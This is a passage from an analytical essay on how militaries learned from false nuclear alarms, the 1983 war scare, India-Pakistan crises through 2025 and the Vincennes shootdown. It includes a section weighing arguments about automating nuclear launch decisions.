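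Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still gives that version. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander admitted that his staff could not replicate the failure, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Blaming a careless technician nevertheless suited everyone who had allowed tests on a live warning computer. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

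Brown told Carter that he had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. From then on, nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Four months later test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days, each time with a NORAD general watching. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March the computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. (A second memo in the same file blames the people who gave him the order.)

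No forces reacted on either day. Before the second test, all the participants had received 72 hours' notice, and they were on an open telephone line when the data came through. The new rule therefore made test data easier to recognise, but it did not keep them out as Brown had promised it would.

The lasting repair was a separate test centre, which NORAD had asked for in the first place. The Air Force spent $16 million on the centre, which began work in Colorado Springs in September 1980. Approvals that normally took a year to eighteen months went through in less than two months. Moving tests off the warning system addressed the cause by keeping test data out of it, even though nobody had worked out exactly how the data had crossed over.

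The Union of Concerned Scientists partly attributes the calm response to low tension between the superpowers that November. By NORAD's figure, computer errors occurred two or three times a year. If each produced a false attack warning, there would be one about every 146 days. If the chance of a real attack on a given day were one in a million in quiet times, the odds that a warning was false would be about 6,800 to one. If that chance rose to one in a thousand in a grave crisis, the odds would fall to about seven to one. If officers then checked the satellites and saw no launch, the odds would return to about 6,800 to one, assuming the satellites would miss only one real attack in a thousand. The chances of attack and of a missed launch are invented, but the calculation suggests why low tension helped in 1979 and why nobody should have to depend on it.

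The two governments learned very little from each other. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by the press report that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The Pentagon drafted a reply that called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting. He said privately that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

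### A faulty chip and a badly designed message

The 1980 alarms had a different cause. On 28 May the warning display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June it showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, within seconds, 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes SAC still sent its bomber and tanker crews to start their aircraft's engines, as its instructions required. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's display began to show missiles too. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), it soon listed 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already landed.

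Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and each post saw different numbers.

The alert procedures continued anyway, in a small, harmless example of what Perrow meant by tight coupling. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, such a conference also signaled the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening, and stayed up for several hours.

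Engineers traced the numbers to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that prepared these messages, and it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so the people in Colorado could not see what they were sending out.

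Programmers quickly added a modification that was supposed to recognise the error if it recurred. On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its system in the same configuration. The modification did not catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. He also worried that officers who had seen several false alarms might ignore a real attack warning.

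The next round of changes was better. NORAD changed the format of its line checks to leave out missile numbers, added software to compare each outgoing message with the original data, and installed a display of what it was transmitting. Data monitors now sounded an alarm whenever a real warning message went out. A White House fact sheet in the National Security Archive's collection describes a telephone link that the command centres would keep open until a review of the system was complete, so that officers could overrule false computer data. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors first.

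Several of these changes would have worked even if the engineers had blamed the wrong part. That was fortunate, because in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark next to this. With the new format, a stray digit in a line check could no longer look like a missile, whichever component had put it there.

NORAD had already improved its response by the second alarm, in June 1980. It launched no fighters, and the president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off.

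The deeper problems took much longer to fix. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use standard military computers that were not designed to handle live data. Eight contractors then worked on the new system under four Air Force offices, and NORAD put off 49 warning requirements for lack of capacity. Hart and Goldwater blamed part of the trouble on purchasing rules that treated warning computers like payroll computers. GAO found no evidence for this and blamed scattered management and the unsuitable machines. NORAD took control of all the contracts and planned to replace the system by 1988. But in 1985 GAO found that "the false events have not stopped", that computers at the different commands still did not process data identically, and that new equipment would not be ready before 1992.

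Officials and scholars have disagreed about how dangerous the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to unleashing nuclear war, because people checked every step and only people could order action. But they saw some confusion at the command posts and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

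Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, was more critical. He thought defence officials blamed a chip or a tape to avoid examining how they had designed the command system. He also noted that a false alarm might have ended differently if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political confrontation. On 15 March 1980, about halfway between the November and June alarms, a Soviet submarine exercise near Japan launched four missiles, one of which briefly appeared to threaten the United States. If that exercise had taken place on 3 June, the sensors would have shown real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason for doubting the display. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, added that American war plans had recently begun to allow for launching missiles before enemy warheads arrived, which weakened the old safeguard of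 waiting for proof.

Sagan seems right about the danger, but NORAD learned more than his account suggests. It repaired the immediate faults within months, with fixes that did not depend on a perfect diagnosis. However, it made these repairs only after a second crisis, and the computers that caused the trouble stayed in service for years.

### Petrov's guess

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system also gave a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds triggered its satellite sensors, and the system reported five American missiles on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that a real American attack would be enormous, since five missiles could do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would only bring retaliation.

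Accounts of what he did next vary. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he broke protocol by not informing his superiors, while Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says he declined to recommend retaliation. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack, which could have led to nuclear war. That is plausible, but senior commanders would still have had to believe the report and order a launch, and nobody knows whether they would have.

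Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many more missiles was good for that night, but it would be dangerous as a general rule. An officer who followed it in November 1979 might have believed the warning, because the screen showed well over a thousand missiles in a scenario written to look like a real attack. The lack of confirmation from satellites and radars exposed the error. An attacker who knew the rule could also send a few missiles at the enemy's leaders and hope that the watch officer would dismiss them.

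Almost nothing is known about what the Soviet military changed afterwards. None of these accounts mentions an inquiry, a repair to the satellites or new instructions for watch officers, and there seems to be no published Soviet counterpart to the American reviews. The Soviet Union may have corrected the fault thoroughly and in secret, but outsiders could not learn from a secret repair, and they have treated Petrov's story as a lesson about his character.

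### How RYAN could confirm its own assumptions

Soviet intelligence also looked for signs of an attack before any missile was launched. Its RYAN program, named after the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", began in 1981 under the KGB, the Soviet security service. The entrepreneur Blank, in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, describes it as a computer model of 40,000 military, political and economic factors. The model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet leaders considered 70 percent safe, and by 1983, in Blank's account, the figure had dropped to 45.

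KGB officers abroad had to watch 292 indicators that NATO might be preparing for war. They counted cars in the White House car park, checked how much blood the blood banks held, and watched for officials with access to secrets moving into protected quarters. Moscow based some of the indicators on the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war and assumed that NATO would prepare in the same way.

A programme like this can confirm its own assumptions without anyone lying. Moscow suspects that the West is planning an attack and asks its officers for signs of one. The officers report the signs they find, but not the many things that look normal, because nobody asked for those. Analysts in Moscow see the warnings accumulate, conclude that the suspicion was sound, and ask for more. Most of the KGB's officers abroad thought Moscow was being paranoid, according to Blank, but they reported what they believed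 their leaders wanted to hear.

If each of the 292 indicators looks alarming on one day in twenty for some innocent reason, such as a late budget meeting or a blood drive, about 15 will look alarming on an ordinary day. If officers report only those, Moscow will receive about 15 warnings a day in peacetime and have nothing to compare them with. The remedy is to find out how often each indicator appears when no attack is coming. A military exercise makes the problem worse because troops practising for war will set off many indicators at once.

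It is much less certain that RYAN frightened Soviet leaders in 1983. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) used the archives of former Warsaw Pact states to show that the programme was nowhere near operational that November. He calls it a fledgling research project, and it remained one for years. This casts doubt on Blank's account of a model that drove Soviet policy. The flaw in the reporting does not depend on the model, because a biased question and obedient officers are enough to produce it without a computer.

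### How near was war in November 1983?

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad in the autumn of 1983. In March President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was also about to station missiles in Europe that could reach Moscow in minutes. NATO then held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps towards using nuclear weapons.

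In the fictional scenario, wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen drew in the superpowers, and Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November they crossed into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons and then nuclear strikes on East European cities.

Those who believe the exercise nearly caused a catastrophe argue that Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack. Soviet commanders put the 4th Air Army on alert, which included preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the American general responsible for Air Force intelligence in Europe, noticed the Soviet preparations and advised against matching them. American officials in Washington understood little of this at the time. A letter Perroots wrote at the end of his tour, together with information from a defector, led a presidential intelligence board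 to reexamine the episode. The board's 1990 review treated the Soviet fear as real and the danger as serious. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) takes the same view, describing a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation.

Miles and other historians, including Mark Kramer, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny, have concluded that Soviet leaders never took the exercise for an attack and never considered striking first. The Warsaw Pact observers in Miles's documents watched it calmly. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and then led the country, had told the head of East German intelligence in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said. Miles accepts that some people in the West sincerely believed there had been a near miss, and that Western files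 contain plenty of support for that belief, but he thinks they were entirely wrong.

Even basic facts such as the exercise's dates took decades to establish. In a 2016 article, Gordon Barrass, a sceptic about the war scare, dated the exercise from 2 to 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a reply to Barrass, used a declassified Air Force report to show that he was mistaken.

The Soviet alert is the alarmists' best evidence, but it may have been only a precaution. SAC's crews started their engines on 3 June 1980 while officers already doubted the warning, and Hart and Goldwater called this a prudent step. The Soviet air force could likewise have taken precautions without anyone in the Kremlin expecting an attack. Miles's evidence is also incomplete, because the files in Prague and Berlin show what Soviet officials told their allies, and a frightened leadership might have kept its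 fear to itself.

On balance, Miles has the stronger case about the exercise itself, because he uses records from the Soviet side, whose fear is in dispute. His documents also show that Andropov had a broader fear. In June 1983 he warned the former American ambassador Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil intent. So Soviet leaders may have worried a great deal about accidental war in 1983 without thinking Able Archer was the start of one.

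Scholars have used the story as evidence about deterrence and behaviour in crises, and some trace Reagan's later opening to Moscow partly to it. If they are right, Reagan drew a sensible lesson from a crisis that may never have happened. Miles notes that so few cases of this kind are known that reinterpreting one changes our understanding of them as a whole. Cold War legends are also hard to correct. Torigian's (2021) review of Miles, *Article Review 1024*, begins with several others that are probably false, including the story that Khrushchev banged his shoe at the United Nations.

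### Would a machine have launched?

The Brookings essay uses Cuba, Petrov and Able Archer to argue against giving AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons. An AI system of the period would have learned from the prevailing doctrine, perhaps through many imaginary scenarios. That doctrine favoured removing the Soviet missiles from Cuba by force, answering an incoming strike at once, and meeting a Soviet nuclear alert with an American one. In each case a person wisely did something else. The essay concedes that a very good AI might also have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people.

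The essay's examples support its argument unevenly. If Miles is right, Able Archer was not a hard test for people or machines. Petrov's reasoning about the size of the attack would have been fairly easy to program. The alarm of November 1979, which the essay leaves out, is a better example. No army has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have had to train a machine on simulated ones, and the false warning that night came from a simulated attack. A system with access only to NORAD's display would have received almost exactly what it had been trained to recognise as an attack.

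The same night also weakens the argument because Brzezinski, unlike Petrov, believed the warning. He wanted to retaliate and was about to call the president. If Gates has the story right, information from other sensors stopped Brzezinski.

Defenders of automation can build on that. They would have machines continuously compare data from satellites, radars and communications, and leave the launch decision to people. A contradiction would then appear as an equipment fault rather than an attack. If Soviet computers had automatically checked the satellite report against a different kind of sensor, Petrov might never have seen an alarm. Missiles also take a fixed time to arrive, so deciding faster than their flight requires gains little. Software that exposes a false alarm in seconds leaves people more of that time to think. NORAD's own repairs support this argument, since several were automatic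 checks.

This is a good answer for the alarms of 1979 and 1980, where the question was whether any missiles were in the air, but it is much less useful for Able Archer. According to Brookings, Soviet intelligence could see NATO crews loading warheads but could not tell that the warheads were dummies. Sharper sensors might have helped with that, but no sensor could have shown whether NATO meant to attack. A machine that tried to infer intent from troop movements and car parks would face RYAN's problem, and could produce a wrong answer faster and with more apparent precision.

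Automatic checks can also fail in the same way as the systems they check. The software that NORAD added after 3 June to catch the error missed it three days later. Duty officers did better because their sensor data came over separate lines that bypassed NORAD's computers. An AI system that merged all the data into a single assessment could remove that advantage, unless its designers kept the original readings in front of the operator. Kania wants several independent ways to check such systems against actual events, partly because an enemy can deliberately fool image-recognition software. She also expects officers who rely on algorithms every day to be less ready than Petrov was to doubt one.

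In the 1980s, the Soviet Union automated part of the launch decision because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. Its system, Perimeter, allowed a few officers in a deep bunker to launch command rockets if contact with the leadership had broken off and nuclear weapons were exploding. The rockets would send firing orders to missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy about leaving that power to so few people with so much automation around them. Perimeter may have been in service into the early 1990s, but Russia has not released the records that would show how it evolved or whether a false alarm ever reached it.

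## India and Pakistan, 1999 to 2025: whether repeated crises teach restraint

The Cold War crises differed so much that it is hard to tell whether anyone handled the later ones better because of the earlier ones. India and Pakistan offer a better test, because they have had a run of similar crises since both became nuclear powers. In most of them, gunmen attacked a target in India or Indian-held Kashmir, India blamed groups it says Pakistan sponsors, Pakistan denied involvement, and India decided how hard to hit back. If leaders learn restraint from experience, they should have shown more of it in the later crises.

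| Crisis | Force used | Limit that held |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seized mountain posts and India retook them | India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir |
| Standoff, 2001–02 | Both armies mobilised for ten months | Neither invaded |
| Uri, 2016 | Indian troops raided across the Line of Control | India did not go beyond Kashmir |
| Balakot, 2019 | Each air force struck the other's territory | Neither hit sensitive military sites |
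| May 2025 | Missiles, drones and strikes on airbases | No crewed aircraft or ground attack crossed the international border |

After the Kargil war, in which the Indian army killed hundreds of Pakistani troops, an official Indian review focused on the intelligence services' failure to notice the intrusion. According to Cohen's *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015), General Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army and soon took over the government, gave no sign that the war had frightened him.

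The next crisis began in December 2001, when gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. In May 2002 another attack killed 30 people at an army camp in Jammu. India's prime minister, Atal Vajpayee, threatened to invade, and Musharraf replied with three missile tests and a nuclear threat. A year later Musharraf told the Washington Post he was "two hundred percent" sure there would be no war, because leaders on both sides understood the hazards. But Indian officers complained that their army had taken weeks to reach the border, which gave Pakistan time to prepare, so they began planning smaller attacks that they could launch faster.

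India did not use force after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in 2008. Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014, and his government retaliated after each of the next major attacks in Kashmir. Pakistan denied that India's 2016 raids had happened, so it did not have to respond. In 2019 it responded to India's air strike at Balakot with air strikes of its own. During that crisis India's air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters. The Indian Air Force drew criticism for exaggerating the damage at Balakot, and in 2025 it made a point of releasing satellite pictures of what it had hit.

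### The missile India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022, with no crisis under way, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Five months later the air force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures. Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation, which India refused.

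If three people could launch a missile by mistake during maintenance, the air force needed to change the equipment or the procedure as well as dismiss the officers. India did not publish its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the air force made either change. The public part of the response was about the operators, as Perrow would have expected.

McClafferty points out in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) that an accident like the stray missile of 2022 could have looked like a deliberate attack during the fighting of 2025 and brought immediate retaliation. Pakistan's calm in 2022 is therefore only weak evidence that the two countries can handle such accidents. At that time, India had never deliberately fired a cruise missile at Pakistan. It has now fired several, so a Pakistani radar operator who sees another one has less reason to assume a mistake.

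### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-held Kashmir. India suspended a river-sharing treaty that had stayed in force through every crisis since 1960. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. Two were in cities in Pakistan's Punjab province that most observers had thought too sensitive for India to hit.

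India left Pakistani military targets alone that night to show restraint, and may have lost aircraft as a result. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds supporting evidence for up to four. Attacking Pakistan's air defences first might have protected the jets, but it would have killed soldiers and made the strikes look like the start of a war. An Indian planner could easily conclude that India should attack the air defences first next time.

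The fighting could have ended there, since India had struck its targets and Pakistan had shot down some Indian planes. But Pakistan sent drones against 15 places in India the following night, according to the Indian government. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* gives a figure of 36 locations for 8 May. Many of the drones were cheap and basic, apparently meant to clutter Indian radar screens and reveal where the defences were. India reportedly responded with Harop drones and the Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon that Scharre used as his example of an autonomous weapon. This was the first time both countries had used drones to do damage to each other.

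In May 2025 drones mostly added confusion, though they might make such exchanges safer because a government can retaliate without risking a pilot and the other side can shoot a drone down without killing anyone. Pakistan publicly denied sending drones until the last night, so Pakistanis saw India's retaliation as a fresh attack. India described its response as in the same domain and of the same intensity, but Pakistan had aimed at fairly small Indian cities, while the Indian drones came down around Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities.

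The drones did not replace heavier weapons either. An Indian air marshal said afterwards that "relentless attacks" by drones had persuaded the leadership to strike "where it would hurt". In the early hours of 10 May, India attacked at least 11 military sites, mostly airbases. One of them, Nur Khan, is in the same military district as the headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons, though more than a kilometre away from it. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India was not aiming at nuclear facilities. Pakistani leaders could still have taken the strike as practice for destroying their nuclear command, which would have made it inadvertent escalation.

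Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at India that night, also for the first time. In the morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and about three hours later the defence minister said there was no such meeting. After phone calls from the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, the two countries' directors of military operations agreed on a ceasefire over their hotline that afternoon. The fighting had killed fewer than 200 people.

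Both governments said they had won. Modi called India's response a "new normal" and promised to strike terrorists wherever they were, without giving in to "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan's foreign ministry said its counterstrikes had restored deterrence and dispelled any illusion of Indian superiority. Each side also claimed to have managed the escalation carefully. In Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war*, written within days of the ceasefire, former US official Joshua White advised scepticism about such claims because much of what happened looked improvised.

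In the Stimson Center's slightly more favourable account, each side sometimes surprised the other, but neither accidentally escalated several steps further than it intended. The armies did not exchange fire along the border south of Kashmir, and the navies only manoeuvred.

### The argument that fear makes leaders careful

Cohen thinks the leaders of new nuclear powers have to learn caution through fear, which would explain why those powers' early years are dangerous. He draws on psychological research showing that frightened people take fewer risks afterwards if they believe they have some control over what frightened them. If escape seems impossible, they have no reason to be careful. In the experiments, pictures of snakes or of the September 11 attacks were enough to make people more cautious in their next choices.

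In Cohen's account, the leader of a new nuclear state hopes the weapons will help him change a border or another arrangement he dislikes. He tries threats or small seizures of land, and eventually causes a crisis in which he expects nuclear war within hours or days. After that he avoids anything that might bring the danger back. Khrushchev stopped challenging the United States over Berlin and Cuba after 1962. In 1969, after Chinese troops ambushed Soviet soldiers on a disputed island, Mao Zedong came to fear a Soviet nuclear strike and moved the leadership out of Beijing. China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.

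Musharraf is Cohen's third case. He "hardly slept" in late May 2002 and feared that nuclear war was imminent. Cohen reports that deaths in the Kashmir conflict had risen from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 by 2001, then fell steadily, and were almost back to their pre-1990 level by 2012. Musharraf also authorised secret talks with India that may have come close to settling the dispute over Kashmir. (Cohen writes later in the same article that 2012 was almost as dangerous as 1999, which is hard to square with those figures.)

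One rival explanation is American pressure, which coincided with Musharraf's fear. After September 2001 Washington wanted Pakistan to stop supporting militants in Kashmir. Cohen replies that Pakistan never really gave in, since it handed no militants to India and released many of those it arrested. But if Pakistan protected the militants after 2002, then fear also changed its policy less than he claims.

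Cohen's theory is also difficult to prove wrong. He says that the Berlin crises did not frighten Khrushchev enough for him to learn from them, and that Kargil did not frighten Musharraf enough either. That may be true, but unless somebody measures fear separately from what the leader did next, any crisis that a leader failed to learn from can be explained as not frightening enough. Cohen does offer a separate measure for 2002. Pakistani newspapers gave the crisis about eight times as much coverage in the last week of May as they had when gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. This shows that the country was paying attention, but it is poor evidence of how frightened Musharraf was.

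The best-known statistical support comes from Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*. He used data on militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force, to test whether states behaved differently the longer they had possessed nuclear weapons. He measured reciprocation, meaning whether the target of a military challenge answers with a military move of its own. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges and to have their own challenges reciprocated, but this effect reversed over time. Horowitz supported the statistical models with illustrative cases.

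This result does not prove that nuclear states become less prone to disputes, though writers sometimes cite it that way. A state could start more disputes every decade while its opponents answered fewer of them. Fewer answers could mean that everyone had grown careful or, less reassuringly, that opponents had learned to give way to an experienced nuclear power. Pakistan also fits the pattern badly, because it answered Indian air strikes with its own in 2019 and again in 2025, roughly three decades after it acquired nuclear weapons, by Cohen's dating.

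### The argument that each crisis starts higher

The opposite view is that leaders who cross a limit and survive learn that crossing it was safe. India's responses fit this view. It sent soldiers over the Line of Control in 2016, sent aircraft into Pakistan in 2019, and fired missiles at airbases in 2025. Each time the fighting stayed limited, so the government could treat that step as the starting point for its next response. One of the 30 experts and former officials whom McClafferty interviewed said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from where the two countries stopped on 10 May.

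Both sides believe they succeeded, which makes matters worse. India may go further next time if it thinks it showed that it can fight under the nuclear threshold, and Pakistan may hit back sooner and harder if it thinks that hitting back stopped India. Another interviewee called this mismatch one of the most alarming elements of the crisis, because it encourages both sides to accept more risk.

Their nuclear doctrines also differ. Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* contrasts India's declared no-first-use policy with Pakistan's posture of deterring threats at every level of conflict. McClafferty places the crisis in the lowest-risk part of Bell and Macdonald's grid, "stability-instability", because neither side seemed to see much to gain from using nuclear weapons first. Pakistani experts tend to reject that description. Pakistan built its posture to persuade India that a large conventional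 attack could lead to nuclear war, and so to leave India no safe way to fight.

Cohen's theory can explain some of this. He wrote about states that want to change the status quo, and in South Asia he had Pakistan in mind. He said much less about the country defending it, and India has taken most of the new steps since 2016. He also argued that leaders learn from their own fear and that reading history cannot have the same effect. He expected their successors to behave similarly because they would probably have lived through the fear too. But Modi was not in the national government in 2002, and in May 2025 the people who showed the most fear were in Washington. A former Indian officer told McClafferty he was confident that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons over the Nur Khan strike, because a nuclear war would hurt both sides equally.

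Whether Pakistan kept to the caution that Musharraf learned depends on whether its security services were behind the attacks in Mumbai, Uri, Pulwama (the 2019 bombing that led to Balakot) and Pahalgam. Their involvement is disputed. If they were behind the attacks, the caution did not last; otherwise, Pakistan may have remained careful while India grew bolder. Most foreign governments accepted India's accusation over Pahalgam in 2025 because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants, but India released very little evidence about that attack.

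Another possible explanation is that India and Pakistan became bolder because their arsenals matured, which would not require either country to have learned anything. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a formal model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. As arsenals become harder to destroy, that incentive shrinks, and a conventional fight looks less likely to end in catastrophe. Kargil does not fit this explanation well, since the two countries fought their deadliest nuclear-era conflict when their arsenals were new.

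The forces clearly learned something, mostly about how to fight. Indian army officers said they had studied the wars in Ukraine and between Armenia and Azerbaijan when designing their drone defences, which seem to have worked well. War on the Rocks also connects India's air and missile strikes to lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East. India also adapted within the four days. After losing jets on the 7th, it spent two days attacking Pakistani radars, and its strikes on the 10th largely got through. These changes are in equipment and procedures, so they will probably outlast the officers who made them, whereas Musharraf's caution depended on him personally.

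### Why the record cannot settle the argument

Three crises of rising severity are weak evidence of a trend, because any three crises that differ in severity would fall in rising order one time in six by chance. Adding the earlier crises does not help, because the order then depends on how severity is measured. The 2025 crisis was the worst since both countries acquired nuclear weapons if judged by the reach of the weapons used, but Kargil was far worse in number of deaths. This is presumably why McClafferty calls May 2025 the most severe confrontation since 1971, while Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, go back only to 1999.

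Studies with larger samples also disagree. Earlier research suggested that two nuclear-armed states are 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller used what they considered better methods and found no significant difference. Since the choice of method can change the result this much, a finding about how nuclear states change over time also deserves caution.

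Outside mediation makes it hard to tell what the two governments would have done on their own. The United States helped end the crises of 1999 and 2001–02 and the fighting in 2025. Leaders who expect Washington to step in can take risks they would otherwise avoid, and they never find out whether they could have stopped by themselves. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "none of our business", then telephoned Modi a day later after seeing alarming intelligence. India denies that American mediation produced the ceasefire. If its leaders believe this, they may rely in the next crisis on a method that has not been tried without American help.

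Technology also changed between crises. Several of the weapons used in 2025 were not in either country's arsenal in 2019, so an officer who remembered Balakot had no experience of responding to several hundred drones. In addition, all the evidence comes from crises that ended without nuclear war. If one of Cohen's frightened leaders had panicked and launched, he would not be counted among the leaders who learned caution.

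On balance, the years since 2016 fit the pessimistic view better, though the evidence is thin. India and Pakistan also showed signs of caution in February 2021, two years after Balakot, when they agreed to a ceasefire along the Line of Control that largely held until 2025. The Stimson Center account predicts that the costs of the last crisis will make both sides careful for a while, but that later crises will be more severe. Both predictions could be correct, because leaders can delay the next fight and still use heavier weapons when they start it.

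Even if Cohen is right that fear makes leaders more restrained, the restraint has to last long enough to offset the danger of the crisis that produced it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crisis frightening enough to change a leader carries a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, and that his caution then cuts the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. He would have to stay cautious and in power for about twelve and a half years to prevent as much risk as the crisis created. Musharraf, by comparison, left office six years after the 2002 standoff.

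Cohen opposes provoking a crisis to teach an adversary caution, because a leader who thinks he is about to lose everything may use his weapons. But the volunteers in the experiments he relies on were in no danger, and they became more cautious after looking at pictures. A convincing simulated crisis might therefore frighten leaders enough to change their behaviour without any risk of war.

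## Navy warships and their combat software: Vincennes, McCain and Gettysburg

Navies already put their crews through simulated battles. On 9 May 1988, off the Philippines, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes practised against 17 American aircraft simulating an attack and had to distinguish them from ordinary air traffic. Eight weeks later, near the Strait of Hormuz, the crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy studied that mistake at length. Two later accidents, a collision in 2017 and an attack on its own jets in 2024, give some idea of how much it retained from that study.

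### What Aegis does and what its crew decides

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis detects aircraft at long range, gives each one a track number, follows many at once and shares this information with other ships. It can also classify targets and match them with weapons. The crew runs it from consoles in the combat information centre.

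Crews decide in advance how much Aegis may do alone by entering rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, based on conditions such as range, height and speed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists the rules that Vincennes was using. One labelled unknown aircraft flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots as assumed enemies. Another made the system query contacts every minute by identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A close-in gun was in automatic mode, but with a hold on firing. The captain had to turn a key to launch the long-range missiles.

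The speed rule could not have marked the airliner as hostile, because the plane was flying at about 380 knots. People assigned the label "unknown assumed enemy" under the task force's written guidance, which told ships to apply it to every aircraft that took off from Iran. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, later had the guidance corrected. Aegis worked as a decision-support system that morning, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking.

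### Seven minutes in July 1988

The Navy was in the Gulf to escort tankers during the Iran–Iraq war. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked USS Stark by mistake, and American commanders then received new rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them before firing. The Navy learned from the Stark to fire sooner, which made it more likely to shoot at an aircraft that posed no threat.

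On 3 July 1988 Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. An operator queried the aircraft and received a military code that he associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a fighter on the ground, because he had aimed the query at the airfield and it did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. A Navy history, *The Fog of War* (Cox 2018), adds that a sailor missed the flight in the timetable because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane was late.

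The crew now believed they were facing a fighter. By Cox's count they sent ten warnings, seven of them on a military frequency, and nobody answered. Recent experience supported their suspicion, because American ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times in the previous month, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. Meanwhile the ship's forward gun jammed, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered a turn so sharp that loose objects flew across the room.

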